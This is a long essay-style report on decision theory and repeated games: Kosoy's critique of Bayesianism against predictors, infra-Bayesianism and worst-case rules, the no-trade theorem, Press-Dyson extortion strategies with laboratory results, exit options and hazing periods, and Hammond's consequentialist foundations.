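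With even stakes, the bettor could still refuse if both sides looked worth exactly zero. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* removes this option by setting the stakes at $1.10 for a right answer and $1 for a wrong one. The values of the two sides then add up to $0.10, so the better side is worth at least $0.05. In the paper's example, the bettor thinks yes and no are equally likely for each of two unrelated questions. Omega knows the answers and decides which question to ask. Whatever the bettor plans to say, he has only one chance in four of being right about both, so three times in four Omega can pick a question he will get wrong. He expects to gain $0.05 a round but loses 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10 = $0.475 on average. To justify refusing, he would have to believe that his answer affects the truth, which is odd when the truth is already settled.

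Kosoy attributes the problem to the agent's false certainty that the world is computationally simple. A Bayesian agent is in effect certain of this because it cannot consider hypotheses that take more computation than it can perform. Omega is not simple, so the agent's prior lacks a grain of truth. But an agent can sometimes learn about things it cannot compute. A commenter imagines a black box that takes a network and reports the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but anyone can find out which one the box reports by giving it a network in which every point is connected to every other. A reply calls such examples contrived and says that no hypothesis class we could specify and learn would contain an exact description of the universe.

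The stopping rule above partly supports the commenter. With only two crude hypotheses about the opponent, both far simpler than Omega, it gets an evidential reasoner out of the game after a few losses. The player's losses in the prediction game therefore come more from holding the prediction fixed than from using simple hypotheses.

Readers gave two main replies to Kosoy's argument, one of which was that a Bayesian can randomise. Kosoy had considered this and agrees that a Bayesian could succeed by breaking ties at random, as players with a reflective oracle do. But she thinks this amounts to her own proposal, which is to choose the policy with the best worst case. That policy is also optimal for a Bayesian whose prior forms a Nash equilibrium with it. However, that prior only permits the player to randomise, so Omega might still beat the player every time.

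The other reply was that an offer is itself evidence. If someone wants to bet against you, they probably think they have an advantage.

### What an offer reveals

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider whether a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop halfway through the season should speculate on it. They prove that private information gives traders no reason to trade if four conditions hold. The traders do not enjoy risk for its own sake, they have already made every trade that would benefit them all, and they agree on how to interpret new information, even if they started with different beliefs. It is also common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable, which means that each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The only remaining motive to trade would be the hope of a favourable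 bet, and another trader's willingness to take the opposite side is evidence that the bet is not favourable. Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke that he would not want to join any club that would accept him.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a $1 bet between two people, A and B. Who wins depends partly on a signal from 1 to 5.

| Signal | Probability that this signal occurs and A wins | Probability that this signal occurs and B wins |
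|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

A learns only which of the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the signal. B learns only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. Suppose the signal is 3. A knows it is 3 or 4 and so expects to win with probability 20/30, or two thirds. B knows it is 2 or 3 and also expects to win with probability two thirds, so if they are naive, they bet.

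They still bet if they think one step further. If A has seen "3 or 4", A can work out that a naive B would accept in either case, so A learns nothing new from B's acceptance. But B would refuse if the signal were 1, because A would then win four times in five. So if A has seen "1 or 2" and B accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for A, and A should refuse. A should also refuse after seeing 5. B can work this out, so B should refuse after seeing "4 or 5", because A would accept only if the signal were 4. A can now infer from B's acceptance that the signal is 3, where the odds are even. Neither expects to gain, so they don't bet if they are even slightly averse to risk.

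A player can reason similarly about an invitation to play. Suppose the opponent pays her prize if she wins and keeps what she loses. If she plays until she wins, a guesser loses 2 on average, so he has little reason to invite her, while a perfect predictor gains by doing so. If perfect predictors always invite her and guessers do so one time in ten, the invitation multiplies the odds that he is a perfect predictor by ten. A player who initially put the probability of a perfect predictor at 1% then raises it to about 9%, and leaves after four losses instead of seven. If guessers invite her only one time in a hundred, she should decline the invitation.

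This does not fully answer Kosoy, because her player chooses which side to take. In Milgrom and Stokey's example, A can bet only on A, so news that lowers the value of that side makes refusing look better. In Kosoy's bets, any news that makes "yes" look worse makes "no" look better by the same amount, so an offer can't make both sides look bad. An offer can be bad news only about the side the player is going to choose. To act on that, she has to treat her own choice as evidence, as a follower of EDT does.

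### Judging each option by its worst case

A player can also refuse to play without treating her choice as evidence if she does not assign a single probability to each outcome. Daniel Ellsberg's urns are the standard motivation for this approach. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference, because red and black would both need probabilities below one half.

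Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that such a person has a whole set C of probability distributions and values an option f by its lowest expected utility among them:

J(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over all distributions P in C.

They proved that a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when those preferences satisfy certain conditions, most of them standard, such as being able to rank any two options consistently. The distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, with the second urn, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives her an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

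In the prediction game, suppose the player's set contains every possible probability p that the prediction is "zero". Saying "zero" is worth 3 − 4p and saying "one" is worth 4p − 1, so either is worth −1 at worst. Leaving is worth 0, so she leaves. If she has a coin that Omega cannot foresee, following it is worth 0.5(3 − 4p) + 0.5(4p − 1) = 1 whatever p is, so she plays.

The single-prior player goes wrong by settling on a p before picking a word. For every p, some word is worth at least 1, so this player values the game at 1 or more. But every word is worth −1 under some p, so a player who picks a word and then considers the worst p values the game at −1. These are the two sides of von Neumann's equation, which are equal only if the player can randomise. Leaving is worth 0, so the first player stays and the second leaves.

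Her set can leave out some values of p. If she thinks only that each of the two predictions has a probability of at most q, the worst case for either word is 3 − 4q. A follower of EDT calculates the same figure for a predictor with accuracy q, so both leave when q exceeds 75%.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares the worst-case rule with a more demanding one, under which an option is better only if it is at least as good under every distribution in the set. By that standard, playing with a coin beats leaving, because it is worth 1 under every distribution. Without a coin, saying "zero" is better than leaving under some distributions and worse under others, so the more demanding rule does not rank the two. The worst-case rule favours leaving.

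Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest the worst-case rule as one way to repair CDT. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer might consider one distribution under which box 1 has a 75% chance of being empty and another under which box 2 does. Buying either box then has an expected value of −$0.25 at worst, so he declines. If he can choose a box by an unpredictable coin toss, and at least one box is always full, he gains at least $0.50 on average under every distribution, so he buys. If he also considers it possible that the seller leaves both boxes empty for people who toss coins, he declines again. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gives him $1,000 more under every distribution.

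Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Kosoy's work, is a full theory of learning built on sets of this kind. An infra-Bayesian bettor facing the two questions keeps every joint distribution the Bayesian could have adopted over the answers and Omega's choice of question. Whatever pair of answers she plans to give, under one of those distributions Omega chooses a question she will get wrong whenever there is one. Betting is therefore worth −$0.475 at worst, so she refuses. If she could choose her answers with a coin that Omega cannot predict, she would be right half the time on either question and gain $0.05 a round on average, so she would accept.

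*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, describes a general way to apply this to predictors. An imaginary opponent called Murphy, after Murphy's law, makes each guess in Omega's place, and the player receives an enormous reward if she tests a guess and it is wrong. Murphy wants her to do badly, so Murphy guesses correctly whenever possible. A player who cannot randomise then chooses as if her act controlled the guess. In the prediction game, she expects every word to match and leaves. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box, unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer. They choose differently because Murphy's guess depends on the player's policy, while the buyer's distributions over the boxes stay the same whatever he does.

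### What the worst-case rule costs

A player who considers every p possible leaves the prediction game before the first round, even if her opponent is only guessing, so she never finds out whether the opponent can predict her. With a 1% prior for a perfect predictor, leaving immediately is worth about 1.89 less than following the stopping rule. She can give up less by considering a narrower set of priors. If she is unsure only whether her prior should be 1% or 10%, her worst case is always the 10% prior, and she leaves after four losses. But she has to choose the highest prior in her set in advance, and if it is above 50%, she doesn't play at all.

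The rule can also make her miss a guaranteed gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* treats as standard a bet in which a person pays qS and receives S if some proposition is true. A Bayesian has one price at which she would be willing either to buy or to sell such a bet. A player whose probabilities for the proposition range from 25% to 75% will pay at most $0.25 for a bet with a $1 stake, will sell it for no less than $0.75, and will do nothing at prices in between. If someone offers her the $1.10 bets on "yes" and "no" one at a time, and she judges each on its own, she refuses both, although together they would guarantee her a gain of $0.10.

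Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one of two such complementary bets. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the single-prior buyer satisfies this requirement and therefore loses money in the Adversarial Offer. They also cite Seamus Bradley's argument that agents with sets of probabilities should not satisfy the requirement.

Kosoy partly answers the charge of pessimism. Suppose the player gives weight t to the worst case and 1 − t to the best case, a compromise known as the Hurwicz criterion. Kosoy shows that for any such player, a purely pessimistic player with a narrower set makes the same choice, so the worst-case rule includes milder attitudes as special cases. In the prediction game, though, even a somewhat milder attitude is dangerous. Either word is worth 3 at best and −1 at worst, so she values it at 3(1 − t) − t = 3 − 4t. If t is below 75%, she speaks,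 and without a coin she loses to Omega every time.

The worst-case rule also makes it hard to stick to a plan. Zollman complains that a player who uses the rule may dislike the result of her own coin toss, and in the prediction game this can lead her to leave. Before the toss, following the coin was worth 1. Once she knows the result, playing the word selected by the toss is worth −1 at worst, while leaving is worth 0. If she reconsiders then, she leaves whichever way the coin lands, and gets nothing from a game that would have been worth 2 if she had followed the coin.

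The natural remedy is to choose a whole policy before the first toss and then follow it, but this requires deciding which moment counts as the beginning. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this difficulty for a version of CDT in which an agent follows the policy she would have committed to before her first decision. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Under this theory, she should take one box, because on Thursday she would have wanted to commit to that. If nobody offers her the peppermint, she should take both boxes, because her first decision then comes after the examination.

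Kosoy's later posts set out a decision rule for infra-Bayesian agents. Adding the same constant to the agent's losses in every outcome can change the rule's recommendations, which does not happen with any of the other decision theories Kosoy compares it with. She suspects that this is an unavoidable consequence of learning but does not yet have an explanation. As the constant grows, the rule approaches an idealised version without this defect. But a tiny change in the probabilities can abruptly change that version's recommendations, and Kosoy thinks this makes it unsuitable for an agent that has to learn the probabilities.

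## Leaving when both players could gain

A player who stops playing against Omega gives up nothing, because she would not have won. Deciding whether to leave is harder when both players could gain by staying. The usual example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the most common payoffs in the literature and the player's payoff listed first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
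|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The player can guarantee her security value of 1 by always defecting. If both always cooperate, each earns 3. An opponent can therefore offer her more than her security value, and he can try to demand something in return.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that do this effectively. The extortioner remembers only the last round and uses its result to set the probability that he cooperates in the next. He chooses these probabilities so that his average gain above 1 is a fixed multiple k of hers, whatever she does. The table shows one such strategy for k = 3.

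| Last round | His gain above 1 | Her gain above 1 | His gain minus three times hers | Probability that he cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only he cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only she cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is 1 if he has just cooperated, or 0 if he has just defected, plus an adjustment equal to the fourth column divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, he cooperates again with probability 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. Over a long match, he switches from cooperating to defecting as often as he switches back, give or take one, so the adjustments must average out to zero. The fourth column must then average zero too, so his average gain is three times hers. This is true however she chooses her moves, so she can't avoid it by randomising or by remembering more of the past.

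If she always defects, he soon does the same and both earn 1 a round. If she always cooperates, he cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven, so she earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and he earns about 3.73. Any change that raises her payoff raises his by three times as much, so a player who adapts to increase her own payoff tends to end up cooperating fully. Press and Dyson simulated ten versions of such a player against an extortioner with k = 5. All ten came to earn about 1.59 while the extortioner earned 3.94, the most his strategy allows.

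The extortioner doesn't have to foresee her individual moves, only that she will drift towards whatever earns her the most. He can then "go to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, and leave his strategy running. Not adjusting gives him the advantage, whereas in Annie Duke's poker match the advantage went to the player who adjusted faster. Similarly, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that when two separate populations play each other, extortion can emerge in the one that evolves more slowly. It cannot last within a single population, where extortioners also meet each other. Two extortioners can each gain three times as much as the other only if both gain nothing, so both earn 1.

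A player who uses Hedge avoids extortion but earns less. She learns to defect, as she does against tit for tat, and gets 1. With a rule that has low policy regret, she would learn to cooperate and get 1.91, even though this means accepting extortion.

### What an outside option is worth

A player who cooperates fully with an extortioner earns (12 + 3k)/(2 + 3k) a round, by Press and Dyson's formula. If the extortioner demands k = 3, that is about 1.91, so she will leave if she could earn 2 a round elsewhere. To keep her, the extortioner can demand at most k = 8/3, because she earns at least 2 only if 12 + 3k ≥ 4 + 6k. The same calculation works for other outside options.

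| Her outside option per round | Largest k he can demand | His payoff at that k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 8/3 | 3.67 |
| 2.5 | 14/9 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 |

A better outside option therefore raises her payoff even if she never uses it. At k = 1 he can only demand equal shares. If she has no outside option better than 1, k has no limit, and his payoff can approach 4.33 while hers falls towards 1.

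The limit holds only if he believes that she would leave, and he has good reason to, because she would earn more by leaving than by staying. Whether he should believe a threat to defect until he relents is less clear, since she would lose 0.91 a round by carrying it out. But he would lose 2.73, and Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it, leaving both worse off. In a letter to Inference (2021), the mathematician Ethan Akin argues that her threat to hold out is more credible than his, because both players will earn 3 if he gives in, whereas she never will if she gives in. Akin accepts that this is a matter of opinion.

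Her option to leave improves her terms only if the extortioner also notices it. If he sets k at 3 and stops paying attention, she leaves and earns her 2, and they lose the 6 a round they could have shared. Even an attentive extortioner has no reason to lower k if he can immediately replace her with someone who has no alternative.

The player should not leave too early. If the match starts with mutual defection, she earns 1 at first and may leave for 2 elsewhere before finding out what cooperating would earn her. Unlike in the prediction game, later rounds may be better than the current one, so it may be worth staying after a bad start.

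### People facing extortionate programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty volunteers from a first-year biology course each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing that it was a program or how long the game would last. They played the same game in units of ten cents, with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. Two of the four programs were extortionate, with k = 3 and k = 1.5. The other two were generous, cooperating readily and taking most of the loss whenever the pair fell short of full cooperation. Against each program, a participant would have earned the most by always cooperating.

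The extortionate programs beat their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs. They made 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, compared with 23.5 and 23.7 for the generous ones. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs. If people had always cooperated with it, the stronger extortionate program would have earned about 37 cents a round.

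Participants could not leave, but withholding cooperation had some of the same effect. Against the stronger extortioner, cooperating 10% less cost a participant 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said that equality had affected their decisions. But some may have been copying the program's previous move. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. The extortionate programs opened with a defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, so anyone who mostly copied would have got stuck in mutual defection without meaning to punish.

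People seem to resist extortion less when there is nobody to persuade. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people knew that they were playing a computer and played for longer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts only made cooperation break down.

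A player who can replace her partners is better placed to extort them. In one version of the experiment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 29 players could replace their partners, and 13 of them became extortionate. These 13 earned 27.1 cents on average, the other 16 earned 22.1, and the extortioners' partners earned 16.1.

### Opponents who defect and leave

Exploiters can also use leaving to their advantage. If people cooperate with strangers and cannot check their history, an exploiter can defect in the first round, collect 5, and leave before his partner can respond. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, call such people serial defectors. They only need to expect that strangers start by cooperating, so they don't need a model of any particular partner. Even grim trigger, the strategy of answering one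 defection by defecting forever, does not deter them, because they can leave to avoid any punishment worse than the end of the partnership.

One defence is to make new partnerships unattractive at first. Suppose everyone defects for the first n rounds with a new partner and cooperates after that. A cheat earns 1 in each of those n rounds, gets 5 by defecting in the first cooperative round, and then starts again with somebody else.

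| Rounds of defection at the start | Cheat's average per round | Average if both then cooperate for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.00 | close to 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 | close to 3 |

An opening of two rounds is enough to make cheating unprofitable for a patient player. Economists call this opening a hazing period or a trust-building phase. It makes the player completely predictable, but an opponent can't profit from that.

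Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, derive the same minimum of two rounds of hazing and calculate how patient the players must be. With two rounds, cooperation can last only if a payoff loses no more than about 38% of its value with each round of delay. Longer hazing raises this limit towards 50%. Accidental break-ups also make cooperation harder to sustain, because every new partnership starts with hazing again. If a partnership has at least a 50% chance of ending by accident in each round, no amount of hazing or patience can sustain cooperation with these payoffs.

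Russell and colleagues also simulated large populations whose members copy more successful strategies. These populations often settled on more hazing than necessary. A player who starts cooperating after two rounds loses to partners who wait for three or four, so the shortest workable sequence has trouble spreading. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) shows that both partners can sometimes do better in equilibrium if they follow different sequences, even when both have the same options and payoffs.

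### When cooperators can leave too

Opponents who defect and leave must find new partners, and whom they find depends on who else is looking. Suppose that cooperators start every partnership by cooperating, stay with partners who cooperate, and leave those who defect. Defectors leave after every round. Everyone without a partner pairs up at random before the next round, and a pair of cooperators breaks up by accident one time in ten. Once the numbers of paired and unpaired players settle, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

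| Share of defectors in the population | Cooperator's average | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.80 | 3.35 |
| 24% | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 1.15 |

When half the population defects, cooperators do better than defectors, even though any new partner can exploit them in the first round. Most cooperators are in lasting pairs, so about three quarters of the people looking for a partner are defectors, who mostly meet each other. When defectors are rare, they do better than cooperators, and their share of the population grows to about 24%. When almost everyone defects, cooperators seldom find each other and do worse than defectors.

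How well cooperators do depends heavily on how long partnerships last. If pairs of cooperators broke up half the time instead of one time in ten, a cooperator in the evenly split population would average 1.76 and a defector 2.66. More cooperators would be looking for partners in each round, so defectors would be paired with them more often.

Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, ran a contest between strategies that had no memory and could leave after each game. Nobody could trace a defector. Schuessler found that self-interested cooperation could still emerge, though most theorists would have expected defectors to flourish. The EdK-Group (2000), in *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, repeated the contest with more strategies, including some designed to exploit the changing mix of players looking for partners, and still found a good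 deal of cooperation.

*The option to leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2010) models individuals who may use any rule that responds to their partner's last action. The population ends up either without cooperation or with a stable mixture, depending mainly on how long individuals can expect to live. The mixture consists mostly of defectors and players of "Out-for-Tat", the strategy the cooperators in the table use. Tit for tat remains rare. Later work by Luis Izquierdo and co-authors found that leaving can sustain cooperation without any other mechanism if lifetimes are long enough.

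In these models, the option to leave helps both cheats and their victims, so its overall effect is not obvious. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated populations with and without the option. It rules out any equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first round, because a mutant who defects and leaves would do better. Even so, average cooperation across a wide range of costs, benefits and partnership lengths was 42% higher with the option. The exact figure depends on the range, but cooperation was at least as high with the option as without it for every combination tested.

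Graser and colleagues give two main reasons. First, leaving sorts people, as in the table. A player who stays and defects against a cheat at least keeps him from exploiting others, which works well while cheats are rare. Once cheats are common, leaving them works better, because they mostly meet other cheats. Second, populations escape from universal defection sooner. Where everyone defects, leaving neither helps nor hurts, so it can spread by chance, and if it does, staying becomes a signal. A newcomer who defects once, stays, and then cooperates with anyone else who has stayed will do better than the rest.

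These simulations leave out mistakes, reputations and any loss from having to find a new partner. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who could opt out cooperated 56% of the time over 60 rounds, compared with averages of 72% and 32% in the two control conditions. This partial cooperation resembles the mixture in the model of Izquierdo and colleagues.

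### Choosing not to play at all

A player can also leave the game instead of looking for another partner. In 2002 Christoph Hauert and colleagues studied voluntary participation in group dilemmas by adding "loners", who take a fixed payoff whatever the others do. We can illustrate this in the two-player game by giving 2 a round to a loner and to anyone paired with one.

If everyone defects, they all earn 1, so a player does better as a loner. Among loners, a few cooperators lose nothing by being willing to play, and they earn 3 whenever they meet each other, so their numbers grow. Defectors can then exploit them, and defection spreads until being a loner is better again. The option to leave therefore lets cooperation recover repeatedly but doesn't make it permanent. This requires a loner's payoff between 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If it were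 below 1, nobody would leave, and if it were above 3, nobody would play. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* notes that models of this kind usually cycle endlessly.

Manfred Milinski, who also worked on the 2014 extortion experiment, led a laboratory test of voluntary participation. According to the German magazine Telepolis, he concluded that dropping out, though unsociable in itself, stops uncooperative behaviour from taking over and repeatedly lets cooperation return. Cooperators, defectors and loners all had the same net earnings.

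## What these games show about consequentialist decision theory

Many of the losing players in these games chose by expected consequences. The fictitious player said the word with the better forecast, the causal buyer took the box with the higher expected value, and the buyer who used Hedge moved towards whatever seemed to have earned the most. Their losses alone do not show that choosing by consequences is irrational, because these players relied on three different claims, and the losses count more against some of those claims than others.

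- Only outcomes matter. A choice should depend on the available consequences and their probabilities, and on nothing else. Decision theorists call this consequentialism, and they mean it as a claim about choice, not about morality.
- An agent should judge each act by its own effects, one act at a time, and not as part of a longer plan.
- While a player compares her options, she may hold her opponent's behaviour fixed.

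An act can change the opponent's later moves, so judging acts by their effects is not always the same as holding the opponent fixed. Against tit for tat, with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, so it is the better act in every round but the last. If she holds her opponent's moves fixed, as Hedge does, she defects. Policy regret measures this mistake, and a causal reasoner who plans ahead does not make it.

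Against Omega, the two claims imply the same choice. The player's word has no effect on the prediction, so if she judges the word by its effects, she has to hold the prediction fixed, and she then speaks and loses.

Both cases are consistent with the claim that only outcomes matter. A follower of EDT who leaves the prediction game may care only about money. She agrees with the causal reasoner about what a win and a loss are worth, and disagrees only about how likely they are. The forum post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* makes a similar distinction between what we suppose when we consider an act and how we score a gamble once we know its possible outcomes. According to the post, online debates about predictors are almost entirely about what we suppose.

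### Hammond's hypothesis

The economist Peter Hammond gave consequentialism a precise form. *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (Levi, 2012) quotes the opening of Hammond's 1988 paper, where he calls it an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts are valued by their consequences. Hammond applied the idea to decision trees, diagrams that show the choices an agent may face, the chance events and the final consequences. His hypothesis is that if two trees offer the same set of possible consequences, the agent's behaviour must lead to the same chosen consequences in both. He also assumes that at any point in a tree the agent behaves as if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.

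These two assumptions have surprisingly strong implications, which Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, reviews in three steps.

If every consequence is certain, the agent must rank all consequences without cycles. Suppose she would choose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. Offered all three at once, she picks one, say tea. Now suppose she first chooses between taking coffee and moving on to a choice between tea and water. If she moves on, she will take water, so she never ends up with tea, even though both trees offer the same drinks. We can build a similar tree if she picks coffee or water from the three.

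If the tree also contains chance events with known probabilities, her preferences must satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose she prefers x to y. In one tree, she gets z with 70% probability and otherwise chooses between x and y, in which case she would choose x. In another tree, she chooses at the start between a 30% chance of x and a 30% chance of y, with z otherwise either way. The possible consequences are the same in both trees, so she must choose the lottery that contains x. If her behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, she must maximise expected utility.

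Finally, the tree may contain events without known probabilities, such as tomorrow's weather. With a few more technical conditions, the agent must then behave as if she had a single probability for each event and updated it by Bayes' rule. All of these probabilities must be above zero. If we replaced the 30% with zero, the two lotteries would be identical, and reversing the argument would make her indifferent between x and y, whatever they were.

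Hammond thinks this shows that critics of Bayesian rationality and proponents of other theories should explain how to make decisions in sequence, not only in a single step. He does not claim that it really justifies Bayesian rationality. His later paper, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022), describes the same requirements as avoiding consequences that an agent could have foreseen she would regret. Hammond borrows an example from Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the standard foundation for subjective probability. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, which seems small next to the price of the car. Then he realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

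Hammond's requirements rule out the worst-case rule because that rule uses a range of probabilities instead of one. He objects to the inconsistency of a player who tosses a coin in the prediction game and then refuses to follow it, since she could have foreseen that she would throw away a gamble she valued. But a player who has a single probability for each prediction, and uses it whichever word she considers, never leaves the game, even against Omega. Hammond's requirements therefore prevent the inconsistency but also exclude a rule that would have protected the player from the predictor.

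### Why an opponent is not a state of nature

Hammond's third step depends on treating whatever the agent is uncertain about as a state of nature, something settled outside the tree. To find out which of two options she prefers, we remove the others and see which one she chooses. Removing options doesn't change the weather, but it may change what an opponent does, because he knows which options she has and will expect her to play differently. Hammond credits this difficulty to Marco Mariotti and Pierpaolo Battigalli, and agrees that it prevents us from treating the other players' strategies as given.

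Bayesian game theory assumes that every player obeys Savage's axioms and that this is common knowledge. Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality*, proved that two of the less controversial axioms are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. The two axioms are ordering, which requires a complete and transitive ranking of acts, and dominance, which roughly requires an agent to prefer an act that does better in every state. He traces the conflict to the framework of states and acts itself.

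A small game, constructed for this report and not taken from Mariotti, shows how ordering can fail. The player picks A, B or C while the opponent guesses her pick. Her payoff is listed first.

| | Opponent guesses A | Opponent guesses B | Opponent guesses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player picks A** | 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player picks B** | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Player picks C** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |

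Suppose both know that she can pick only A or B. Guessing A then always earns the opponent more than guessing C, so he will not guess C. Whether he guesses A or B, she earns more from A than from B, so she picks A. The same reasoning leads her to pick B when only B and C are available, and C when only A and C are available. If we infer her preferences from these choices, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Yet she has made no mistake in any of the three games. Her choices form a cycle because removing an option changes what the opponent will do.

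Mariotti concluded that "a divorce is required between game theory and individual decision theory". He later argued, in *Decisions in games* (1997), that other foundations for game theory are at least as convincing as the Bayesian one. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn takes the opposite view in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*. He holds that other people and their behaviour are as much a part of the outer world as anything else, though a complicated part, so a theory of individual decisions needs no revision for games. Kadane and Larkey's advice to form probabilities about an opponent and play the best response fits this view.

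Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, found the same difficulty in the definition of subjective probability. A player's probability that her opponent will show heads is defined as the number p that makes her indifferent between winning a dollar with a known chance of p and winning a dollar if he shows heads. But in most games she has no move that pays a dollar if he shows heads, and adding one changes the game.

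Instead of changing the game, we might let the row player place a side bet. A bet that pays her 8 if the opponent plays Left adds the same amount to her payoff whatever she does, so it should not affect her choice. In the example below, each player makes such a bet, the row player on Left and the column player on Top.

| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs with both side bets |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 1, 1 | 9, 9 |
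| Top, Right | 0, 0 | 0, 8 |
| Bottom, Left | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Bets can change what players expect of each other even when they leave each player's incentives unchanged. The game has the same Nash equilibria with and without the bets. In the original game, two sensible players would expect Bottom and Right, which gives them 7 each. With the bets they could get 9 each from Top and Left, so Bottom and Right is no longer the obvious choice.

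Keeping the bet secret does not help much either. If the opponent thinks the player might have a side bet, his view of the game has already changed. If he is certain that she has none, his belief is false, and Aumann and Dreze find it incoherent to call that belief knowledge.

### A copy of the player who only bets

Battigalli suggested a way round the difficulty, and Hammond adopts it. Each player has an imaginary copy with the same tastes and beliefs, who stands outside the game. The copy can bet on how the other players will play, but nothing it does affects their payoffs. In Hammond's version, the copy moves first and the other players don't know what it has chosen. They therefore have no reason to change their behaviour, whatever bets we offer the copy.

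This removes the cycle from the guessing game. The player can still pick any of the three options, so the opponent's guesses stay the same whichever pair we offer the copy. Suppose the copy thinks the opponent has a 50% chance of guessing A, 30% of guessing B and 20% of guessing C. Then A is worth 1.1 to the copy, B 0.7 and C 1.2. The copy chooses C over A, A over B, and C over B, which is a consistent ranking.

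From enough such choices, we can work out the copy's probability for each of the opponent's strategies. Hammond then gives the copy a tree with the same options and payoffs as the player's in the game. The two now face equivalent problems, so his hypothesis requires them to choose alike. The player should therefore also maximise expected utility, using the copy's probabilities. As before, no probability may be zero. Hammond applies this requirement at least to every strategy that survives repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies.

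The device was meant for opponents who respond to a player's options. The following is a test of whether it also works against an opponent who foresees her choice, and is original analysis, not a published result. The player faces one round of the prediction game against Omega, whose predictions of her are 99% accurate, and the copy bets on those predictions.

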